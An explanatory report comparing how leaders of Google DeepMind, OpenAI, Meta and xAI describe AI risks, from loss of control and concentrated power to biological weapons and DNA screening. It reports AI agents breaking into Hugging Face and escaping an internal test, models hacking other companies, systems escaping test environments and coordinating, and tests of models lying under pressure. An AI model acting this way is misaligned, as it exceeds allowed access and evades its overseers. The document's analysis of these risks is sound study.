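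The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when the company should add safeguards to a model, includes harmful manipulation, a danger that Hassabis rarely mentions. This category covers AI that someone could use to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale. It is the category closest to the case of a government entrenching itself, since a ruling party could use such a system on voters. The framework also covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research and systems that might resist human control.

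Google (2026) focuses its company-wide annual responsibility report on "agentic and frontier risks." Its measures include protecting AI agents from manipulation by attackers and marking AI-generated content so that people can identify it. Google also counts broad access to AI as part of responsibility. The report therefore gives more attention to AI's benefits than Hassabis does when he describes his two risks, though he discusses the benefits at length elsewhere.

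Sundar Pichai emphasizes opportunity even more than Hassabis does when he addresses governments. In Paris in 2025, he said the biggest risk could be missing out, which is not one of Hassabis's two risks. Both men attended the Delhi summit a year later. Hassabis warned interviewers about bad actors and loss of control, while Google published Pichai's speech as *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (2026). The title is better evidence of how Google wanted people to remember the speech than of what Pichai believes. He had named loss of control as the downside of AI on *60 Minutes* in 2023.

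The difference between the two men matters more since August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a shift away from daily management. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Google's Gemini models, and reports to Pichai. Hassabis no longer ran the laboratory when he gave his warning in Dublin two months later.

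## OpenAI and Sam Altman's changing list of dangers

Altman's list of dangers has changed since April 2025, while Hassabis has named nearly the same two throughout. In July 2025 Altman said he worried more about an adversary of the United States getting superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) first than about AI systems escaping human control. By September 2026 he was warning about loss of control and concentrated power, and he no longer listed an adversary getting superintelligence first as a separate danger.

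### The three "scary categories" of July 2025

Altman gave the earlier list on July 22, 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on capital rules for large banks. Rob Blackwell of the financial company IntraFi said from the audience that decades of science fiction had told people AI would eventually kill them all, and asked what kept Altman up at night. Altman answered that there were "three sort of scary categories," according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025).

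In the first category, "a bad guy gets superintelligence first" and misuses it before anyone else has a system strong enough to defend against it. Altman imagined an adversary of the US designing a bioweapon, taking down the power grid, or breaking into the financial system and taking everyone's money. He said OpenAI kept warning about what its models could do in biology and hacking, but the world wasn't taking the warnings seriously. This fear is also an argument for speed, since one obvious way to keep an adversary from getting superintelligence first is to build it sooner.

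The second category was loss of control, which he compared to a science fiction film in which the AI won't let people turn it off. He called it "less of a concern to me than the first category," but very grave if it happened. This suggests he thought it less likely, not less harmful. Earlier in the session he had said that people get confused about whether they want AI to be a tool or a creature, and that he was "very much in the tool camp," a view that gives a reason to worry first about who uses it.

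In the third category, the models "kind of accidentally take over the world." People come to rely on systems they can't understand, without the models rebelling or anyone meaning any harm.

Altman explained this with a story about chess. When he was a child, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the champion Garry Kasparov, and Altman's father said that nobody would play chess again. Then people found that a human choosing among the computer's suggested moves played better than the computer alone. Altman said this advantage lasted only a few months, until the computer became so good that the human partner no longer understood what was going on and only made it play worse.

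He then imagined a US president whose best option is to follow the advice of a future "ChatGPT-7" without really understanding it. He could also see himself handing OpenAI over to the same system. Each decision to defer might be correct, he said, but together they would move much of society's decision-making to a machine. He saw an early form of this in young people who tell ChatGPT everything and do whatever it recommends. That felt "bad and dangerous" to him even if the advice was better than a therapist's.

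This kind of dependence fits the *International AI Safety Report*'s broad definition of loss of control, but at the Federal Reserve Altman used the term only for machines that disobey. He ranked that danger below misuse and didn't say where accidental takeover ranked.

### The two dangers of September 2026

The later list appeared in a series of posts on X on September 14, 2026. Amodei had just published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could coordinate a slowdown. Altman supported pacing but wrote that companies didn't need to wait for a waiver or a law (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

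One of Altman's posts described two ways in which AI progress "could go very badly." The first was humans losing control of AI, which he called unacceptable. He wrote that safety and alignment techniques had to stay ahead of what the models could do. The second was AI concentrating enormous power in one person, company or country. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his example of a person or company using a very powerful AI "to impress their worldview onto everyone else," with results that could be "extremely dystopian."

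Altman wrote that avoiding both dangers meant "walking a narrow middle path." According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman meant a path on which no single country or laboratory accumulates outsized power. The path is narrow because reducing one danger can increase the other. One heavily guarded laboratory might control its AI better than a dozen competing ones, but it would be extremely powerful. Giving everyone advanced AI would spread that power but leave many more systems to control.

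| Danger | July 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by an adversary | Named first, ahead of loss of control | No separate place, though a hostile country could gain concentrated power |
| AI systems that disobey people | Named second, "less of a concern" | Part of the first danger |
| Dependence on AI that people can't understand | Named third, "quite scary" | No separate place, though it could count as losing control |
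| Concentrated power | Only in the form of an adversary's lead | The second danger, from any person, company or country |

Concentrated power rose the most. In 2025 the danger was that an enemy of the United States would gain the lead, but the 2026 wording also covers American companies, including OpenAI. Loss of control also rose, though perhaps by less than the two lists suggest, because Altman now seems to use the term more broadly. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that in a November 2026 podcast interview he warned that people might "intentionally or accidentally" cede control of the future to far more capable systems and be unable to get it back, which would also describe the president who follows ChatGPT-7.

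Altman's two dangers do not include bioweapons, blackouts or bank theft. The limited space of a post may partly explain this, as may the fact that he was writing about outcomes to avoid rather than everything that worried him. But he also discussed independent auditors, the drawbacks of pacing and the weaknesses of older safety policies in the same series of posts, and he named the same two dangers on the November podcast, where he had far more time.

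Altman's remarks in October suggest that he came to treat ordinary misuse as more tolerable. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, reports his view that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them. Less than two weeks earlier, he had told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. The two statements are consistent if he separates everyday harm from catastrophe. An engineered pandemic would clearly be a catastrophe, so he can't have meant that all misuse is tolerable, but it is less clear whether an attack on a power grid would count as one.

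### Earlier and later statements

Neither danger was new to Altman. In 2015 he ranked superhuman AI above an engineered virus in severity, an order closer to the September 2026 list than to the one he gave the bankers. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* contrasts his 2015 language with his later appeal to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI.

Altman spoke to the bankers at the Federal Reserve during a more optimistic period. A month earlier, in June 2025, his essay *The Gentle Singularity* predicted that the 2030s might not be wildly different from the present in the most important ways. The Future of Life Institute cites the essay as a sign that he had tempered his warnings. Yet it also proposed solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country held too much of it. He was therefore already considering the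 dangers of misalignment and concentrated power before the Federal Reserve talk.

OpenAI's official language was graver by that November. In *AI progress and recommendations*, the company admitted that it didn't know how to think about systems that could do work that would take a person centuries. The Future of Life Institute quotes a passage in which OpenAI treated the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic." The company also wrote that safety research could help the world decide whether the field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself, and that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them.

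Misuse was still prominent in January 2026, when Altman told a group of AI developers that biological safety was the year's greatest danger, according to Longport. By April he was emphasizing it less. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) opened with a choice between a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which power is spread among people. New pathogens and cyberattacks came up only under resilience, the fourth of five principles. Alignment got even less space. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed to keep doing good technical work on it and might sometimes have to solve serious safety problems with governments before going further.

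OpenAI emphasized control more in June. Its *Built for broad benefit* said an automated AI researcher should remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people." The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* notes that OpenAI had previously aimed for a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028. Altman and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, now expected AI to do a significant part of the research alongside people, and called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

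OpenAI made its strongest statement on control on November 30, 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety measures and human abilities improved. They argued that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

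Here the chess story is used to argue for a limit on AI. In 2025 Altman offered no remedy for a president who can't understand good advice, beyond saying that OpenAI was studying how young people rely on ChatGPT. Limiting the gap between people and machines would at least address the cause. But the limit would be hard to apply, because AI can be far ahead of people in mathematics and behind them in other work, and someone would have to decide which abilities count.

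### Three explanations for the change

The incidents of summer 2026 are the most obvious explanation. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as details emerged. The remedies Altman described in September fit this explanation well. He wrote that older safety policies had focused on releasing finished models, and that OpenAI now prepared a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any training run likely to raise a model's abilities significantly. Checks before release would have come too late in July, because the agents escaped during an internal test.

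The incidents can't explain everything, because Altman was already warning about concentrated power in April. The timing of his posts is also ambiguous, since they came about two months after the break-in but only days after Amodei's essay and Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. Altman had also faced pressure from his own staff. When reporters questioned him in Congress that summer, he called an employee petition for pacing "very important," according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. The incidents may have influenced him partly through the people they alarmed.

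OpenAI's case for broad access to AI better explains the attention to concentrated power. If the danger is that a few people will control AI, giving everyone access looks like the remedy, and OpenAI sells that access. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that Altman's alternative to concentration in April was broad access for users, not a variety of competing providers, which lets OpenAI remain a central supplier while presenting itself as a force for decentralization. The November statement partly answers this objection, since Altman and Brockman wrote in it that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

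OpenAI's interest in broad access to AI could also help explain why misuse became less prominent, but it can't explain the change by itself. Misuse is the main risk of giving powerful AI to everyone, so a company that wants broad access has a reason to talk about other dangers. But OpenAI already had that interest in July 2025, when it was selling ChatGPT to the public and Altman put misuse ahead of loss of control. The interest also doesn't explain why he would propose limits on superintelligence that, if strict, would restrict OpenAI's own products.

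Some of the examples probably changed because the audience did. A thief emptying the financial system is an example that suits bankers, and Altman had already told them that he was "very nervous" about AI-enabled fraud. But he also named biological dangers to developers six months later, so he wasn't emphasizing misuse only for bankers. He has raised the dangers on the September list with other audiences too. He had warned about control by a few companies or people on a podcast in August, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports, and he repeated both dangers on another podcast in November.

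The politics of September also make it less likely that Altman was simply appealing to Washington. President Trump was describing AI as a race with China that the United States had to win, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), and Vice President Vance said the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse." A warning about a foreign adversary would have suited that audience better. Altman had made a similar argument in July, when he described the AI race as one between democracies and authoritarians, according to Stan's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (2026). But in September he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." He may have been writing for AI researchers and his own employees, which would make audience a better explanation than it first appears.

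The incidents best explain why loss of control rose on Altman's list of dangers, and the case for access best explains why concentrated power did. OpenAI's internal risk assessments from before and after July 2026 would test the first explanation. If the company's leaders had already ranked loss of control above misuse in the spring, the break-in changed what Altman said in public more than what he believed.

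Asking Altman Blackwell's question again at another banking conference would test whether his answer depends on his audience. If he again put the adversary first, the September list would look like a message for particular listeners. Whether an interest in broad access explains the dangers OpenAI emphasizes could be tested by watching what the company does when its two stated dangers call for different decisions. That interest would be hard to square with holding back a profitable model because OpenAI couldn't control it well enough, or with accepting a limit on OpenAI's own share of the world's most capable AI. Such a limit is a more demanding commitment than a limit on how capable everyone's AI may become.

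## Meta and xAI: Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk

Mark Zuckerberg was warning about concentrated power more than two years before Altman put it on his September 2026 list. He rarely talks about extinction, and when he does, he usually says that other people worry about it too much. Elon Musk often talks about extinction and has estimated its probability, but xAI, which he founded, says very little about it.

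### Zuckerberg's early views

When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical." According to Lovely, he compared people with this fear to people in the 1800s worrying that planes might crash. He said people built planes first and made them safe later, and that nobody would have built one if safety had come first. The comparison works only if AI's early failures are small, because people can't learn from a disaster that kills everyone as they do from a plane crash.

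Lovely also quotes Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* on a dinner at Zuckerberg's home, where he and several of his researchers tried to talk Musk out of his fears. They told him that the AI systems of the time could play simple video games and do little else, and that anyone could switch them off. Musk replied that AI was improving so fast that it might become dangerous before anyone noticed. Metz writes that Zuckerberg also didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

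By April 2024, Zuckerberg was more careful, saying only that the coming year's work was nowhere near an existential risk. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying he stayed up at night worrying more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI," which could be a hostile government or a company. He thought the concern about bioweapons made sense, but he called deception by AI systems a longer-term, theoretical risk and said Meta focused more on the risks it could already see. He had thus put misuse ahead of loss of control more than a year before Altman did so at the Federal Reserve.

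### Intentional and unintentional harm

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, explaining why Meta let anyone download its Llama models. He divided the dangers of AI into harm that the people running a system don't intend and intentional harm by bad actors.

This resembles the distinction between loss of control and misuse, but unintentional harm is much broader than loss of control. Zuckerberg's examples ranged from a chatbot that gives bad health advice to a system that copies itself or pursues a goal at humanity's expense. Grouping them together makes the extreme cases look like ordinary product faults that engineers find and fix.

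Zuckerberg argued that open models were safer against unintentional harm because outsiders could inspect and test them. This is a good reason to expect outsiders to find faults, but a weaker reason to expect the faults to be fixed, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

Zuckerberg thought that if individuals or small groups used AI models to cause harm intentionally, large institutions could hold them in check by running the same models with more computing power. He argued that keeping American models closed would achieve little against hostile states, because a model fits on a thumb drive and spies could steal it.

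A year later he was less sure about releasing everything. In July 2025 he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter from Meta, that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. Dataconomy called this a noteworthy change because he had consistently presented open models as what set Meta apart from its competitors.

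The letter doesn't name any of the novel concerns. Zuckerberg was more specific about his competitors. He wrote that some of them wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output." He also reported, as a sign of progress, that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves. Five months later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described letting AI systems train themselves as the ultimate risk.

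### The balance of power

In July 2026 Meta began an advertising campaign for AI optimism with a video that invited viewers to "call us dreamers," as Axios reported in *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). The following month Zuckerberg published his fullest account of AI's dangers, the 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. PPC Land found that the essay uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times but never uses the word "advertising," although advertising is Meta's main source of income.

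He said in an interview about the essay that centralization worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about," according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

Zuckerberg wrote that people want different things, so no single superintelligence could serve everyone's values at once, and nobody should try to build one benevolent system and trust it. In his view, safety would come from many systems with different owners, which would check one another as people and institutions do in a democracy.

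He illustrated this with lawyers. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He made the same argument about hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would find and repair security weaknesses.

Both examples suit Zuckerberg's case because the same ability serves attack and defense. Attack and defense are less alike in biology, where someone who owns a superintelligent biologist is still exposed to another person's virus until somebody makes and distributes a vaccine. Zuckerberg partly accepted this, since his remedies for biological risk included controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments. He also urged humility, because there were few precedents to show how likely such attacks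 were.

The essay does discuss existential risk, but it again focuses on who owns AI rather than whether people can control it. Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no other system could then check them.

His solution also assumes that AI systems with different owners would compete rather than cooperate against people. Axios pointed out that he was writing while AI systems were escaping test environments and exchanging information on message boards. Systems that can coordinate in a test might do so elsewhere, and there is little evidence yet on whether having different owners would prevent it.

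Zuckerberg himself identified another weakness, writing that a self-improving AI system might get 100 times more intelligence from the same computing power and become stronger than everyone else combined. He therefore wanted laboratories to commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals.

By his own figure, a majority of computing power might not be enough. If self-improvement made computing power 100 times more effective, a system using 2% of the world's supply would have the equivalent of 200%, compared with 98% for everyone else. The commitment could work if the systems that serve people quickly got the same efficiency gains, but whoever controlled the self-improving system would have to share them.

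### Objections to Zuckerberg's account

Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked the reporters what made Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable."

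Others doubted that Meta was the right company to spread power. Yank-Jacobs (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are important, but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everybody used its models.

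Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and he gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releasing models. But he acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company, which limits how independent its directors can be of him.

In September, after Amodei and Altman had called for slower development, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that companies already had good reasons to be careful. He argued that people won't use an AI agent that doesn't do what they ask, and that a company whose model causes harm faces heavy liability. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same.

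These incentives should work well against an agent that disobeys its user, because the user will notice and stop using it. They do less to stop an agent that obeys its user and harms someone else. Liability would cover some of those cases, but it could not cover one that ended civilization, because no court could make the company pay.

### Alexandr Wang and Meta's safety framework

Meta's technical leaders have changed their tone more than Zuckerberg has. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called concerns about existential risk "complete B.S.," according to the Future of Life Institute. Wang, the chief AI officer, joined the June 2026 letter on AI-derived bioweapons. He went much further in November, after an Anthropic employee published a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

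Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement," meaning AI that keeps building better AI without limits, or of AI a thousand times smarter than they were. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) also quotes him attacking the "lazy thinking" in the industry that treats such an outcome as inevitable.

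Wang presented this as consistent with Meta's policy, and cited Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve people. The two men agree on that, but they differ on control. Zuckerberg's essay accepted that an AI system directing its own goals isn't inherently harmful as long as people keep the balance of power, whereas Wang doubted that people could keep control of a vastly superior system. If Wang is right, giving everyone such a system would not solve the problem, because nobody could control their own.

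The first version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, focused on misuse. It named two areas of catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. In each, Meta asked whether its model would help an attacker cause a specific disaster. The framework set no separate threshold for AI systems escaping human control. In 2024, Zuckerberg had likewise taken bioweapons seriously and treated deception by AI as theoretical.

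### Musk's probabilities

Musk has given several estimates of the danger, and they don't all describe the same outcome. According to the Future of Life Institute, he told US senators in September 2023 that there was "some chance – above zero" that AI would kill everyone. At a Saudi summit in 2024 he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would go bad, which could include outcomes short of extinction. In February 2025 he put the chance of annihilation at 20%.

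Musk's estimate has barely changed since. In September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI destroying humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Musk has never published a calculation behind the estimate, so it is best read as a statement of how worried he is.

In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a video interview from July, Musk predicted that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that people will no longer be in control in ten. According to Zhao, in *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview"), he compared people to chimpanzees, who could hardly expect to stay in charge of a far more intelligent species.

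Musk still thinks the most likely result is extraordinary abundance, so his 10 to 20% estimate excludes a future in which AI runs the world and treats people well. If catastrophe includes the permanent loss of human control over society, then the outcome he considers most likely, and describes as mostly good, is a catastrophe. It is also the "handover" of society to AI that Wang said nobody should accept.

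The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked him whether he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20% chance of exploding and killing him. Zhao reports that he said yes, and added that all anyone could do was reduce the chance of a bad result. Unlike a rocket passenger, however, most people exposed to the risks of AI never agreed to take them.

Musk said he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. He also wasn't sure anyone should press a button that would stop it (Il Foglio, 2026). He proposed that the leading companies meet every week or two to discuss safety, and that competitors get a week or two to test any much more advanced model before its release. Under his proposal, government would step in only as a last resort, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Musk also joined the calls for slower development that September.

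Musk mentions the danger of AI more often than most executives, but he often sounds resigned or amused, which gives listeners little reason to act on it. In July 2025 he said he would want to be there to see it even if AI turned out badly for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). At a conference in September 2026, he answered a question about the threat by joking that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* ("Elon Musk's humorous response to the AI threat").

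### Truth-seeking and political bias

Musk's main idea for making AI safe is to make it seek the truth. In an April 2023 television interview with Tucker Carlson, he proposed a "TruthGPT" that would try to understand the universe. He thought such a system would be unlikely to wipe people out because they are an interesting part of the universe. He launched xAI three months later with the stated aim of understanding the universe.

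This is also why he treats political bias as a danger. In his view, developers who train a model to give politically acceptable answers are teaching it to lie, and a powerful system that has learned to lie could do terrible things. He often cites HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills astronauts after its makers order it to hide the purpose of their mission.

Musk's real-world example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 generated images of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers and responses saying that misgendering someone would be wrong even to prevent a nuclear war. He fears that a system with such priorities and enough power might eliminate people to eliminate misgendering.

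This argument is partly sound, because deception makes loss of control much harder to detect, which is why Hassabis also singled it out. A model that reported its reasoning honestly would be easier to correct.

But honesty and curiosity don't make an AI system care about people. A biologist can find mice fascinating, tell the truth about them and still dissect them. Similarly, an AI system could understand humanity perfectly and still pursue a goal incompatible with human survival. Musk hasn't shown why training a system for truth would lead it to promote human flourishing, even if it finds people interesting.

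Grok's record also shows how hard it is to remove bias by instruction. In July 2025, after xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and the company apologized. Musk wanted a more truthful model, but pushing it away from one set of political views made it less truthful.

### What xAI publishes

The Future of Life Institute's finding that xAI doesn't share information about extreme risks applies to xAI's public communication. The company does have a safety policy, the Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which covered loss of control and malicious use, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

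To assess loss-of-control risk, xAI relied partly on a test called MASK, which measures how often a model under pressure states something it doesn't believe. This fits Musk's view that lying is the root of the danger and that an AI system trained to lie could kill people. But the framework allowed xAI to deploy any model that lied in fewer than half of the test's cases, which is a very loose limit given that view.

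The framework is also far less alarming than Musk's own statements. It gives no probability of annihilation and doesn't discuss his expectation that people will lose control within ten years. On the day Wang published his warning in November 2026, Musk was promoting SpaceX, xAI's owner, on X and promising that it would use "a lot of SI," or superintelligence, according to Giella.

### The case for each man

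The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and their laboratories publish work on how to keep control of advanced AI. Zuckerberg, by contrast, treats extinction risk mainly as a reason to distribute AI widely. Musk gives higher estimates of extinction risk than most of his competitors, but xAI has published much less work on controlling advanced AI.

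Zuckerberg's best defense is that unchecked power has a long history of doing harm, while no AI takeover has ever happened. His April 2024 forecast about the following year also held up. He also avoids a contradiction that troubles his competitors, because he doesn't claim to be building something that will probably ruin most people's lives. He wrote that he couldn't understand why anyone who believed that would rush to build it. He has shown that a single superintelligent system would be dangerous, but not that many of them would be safe.

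In Musk's defense, he called AI an existential threat in 2014, long before he had an AI company to promote, and he hasn't withdrawn the warning now that he has one. If nobody can stop the technology, it is reasonable for someone who fears it to build it more carefully than others would. xAI's silence may also matter less than another company's would, because Musk controls xAI and his own statements reach more people than any policy document.

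That defense depends on xAI being more careful than its competitors. Musk's interviews can't establish this, and a framework that allows so much lying is evidence against it. The peer review he proposed would be a better test, if competitors could examine the next Grok model before its release and publish what they found.

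## Biological weapons as the shared example

AI companies agree about biological weapons more than about any other danger. Even Zuckerberg takes them seriously, and xAI's safety framework covers them. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), every safety framework that a frontier AI laboratory had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.)

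The agreement seems to hold in private too. In July 2026 Axios reported that its journalists ask almost every AI leader they meet which risk worries them most, and that almost all name a deadly pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly for anyone to stop. Axios called this scenario plausible rather than likely, and cited a survey of AI researchers in support.

The report doesn't include these leaders' names or how many there were, so nobody can match the answers to individuals. Private answers are still useful, because an executive has less to gain from them than from a speech.

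### The uplift argument

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge and skill that few people have, and most of those people have no wish to hurt anyone. If AI offered similar expertise to anyone who asked, more of the people who want to cause mass death could try to make one. Anthropic compares AI with the internet, where information is often contradictory, and says a sufficiently advanced model could help someone who gets stuck, which a website can't do.

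Anthropic gives two reasons for its special concern about biology. An infectious disease can spread far beyond its first victims, which most weapons can't do. Laboratory materials and equipment have also become cheaper and easier to get, so the remaining protection depends more on people lacking the know-how. Even so, Anthropic describes the danger as low-probability and high-impact, and says its staff disagree about its size.

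An attacker still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and the persistence to carry on after failures. People can accept the same facts about these barriers and still disagree about the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each of three independent barriers, and so a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all of them. AI that removed one barrier completely would raise this to 1 in 100. A sceptic could correctly say that the attempt would still fail 99 times out of 100, and a worried executive could correctly say that the danger had grown tenfold. How much the increase mattered would depend on how many people tried.

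In *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites a study that found biological agents in only 0.02% of historical terrorist attacks. He also recalls the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, and attributes them to a microbiologist who had worked at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. That case fits the claim that expertise is a barrier, since the attacker was an expert. It also suggests that the most dangerous person may be a trained insider who needs little help from a chatbot.

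### The June 2026 letter to Congress

On June 4, 2026, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed an open letter asking American legislators to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA and RNA. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and Meta's Alexandr Wang signed too. Zuckerberg and Musk did not, nor did anyone else from xAI. Two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress, organized the letter.

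The other signatories include former national security officials, biologists, and the heads of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, also signed.

Researchers order synthetic DNA online for work such as vaccine development. The letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) asks for a law covering companies that sell synthetic DNA and manufacturers of the machines that produce it. Before shipping, they would have to check each order for sequences of concern and confirm that the customer is legitimate. Providers would also keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that screening missed. The letter urges Congress to act "this session" and suggests that states consider their own requirements.

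None of these duties falls on AI developers. The letter doesn't ask for tests of AI models, safeguards on chatbots or limits on releasing open-weight models. It also makes more cautious claims about AI than much of the coverage did. The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article says the executives were warning that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons." The letter calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and says the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

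A good reason to put the duty on sellers is that a check on DNA orders works whether a customer used an AI model with safeguards, one with its safeguards removed, or no AI at all. But the check covers only one step, and AI companies can still decide what information their models provide.

Many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, and in 2009 some formed an international consortium for this purpose. The Institute for Progress argues that two decades of voluntary measures haven't covered enough of the market. According to Quartz, opponents of a mandate say that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that compliance could burden smaller companies.

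Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill to require screening, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), on January 29, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. A separate bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, followed in the House. Neither had become law by November 12, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urged the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which would be after the letter's deadline.

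The White House acted first, with a narrower policy issued on November 5. It will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a later administration could revise it.

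A law covering the whole US market might also spread screening abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers could adopt screening to keep selling to American customers, even without a treaty. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The risk is real because established DNA companies that already screen their orders would gain from a law that imposed the same costs on their competitors.

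### What models know about biology

The companies' most striking evidence comes from tests of knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 model scored 0.56 on the test, while the experts averaged 0.221.

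Anthropic's models aren't the only ones to produce such results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that helped develop the test, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it outscored every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests. The results were less conclusive on tasks that required a series of steps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, so those tests can no longer show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

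A model's test score doesn't show what a person can do with the model, so researchers also run uplift trials, which compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, who worked on difficult problems on a computer, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Biologists with only the internet had taken four of the same tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

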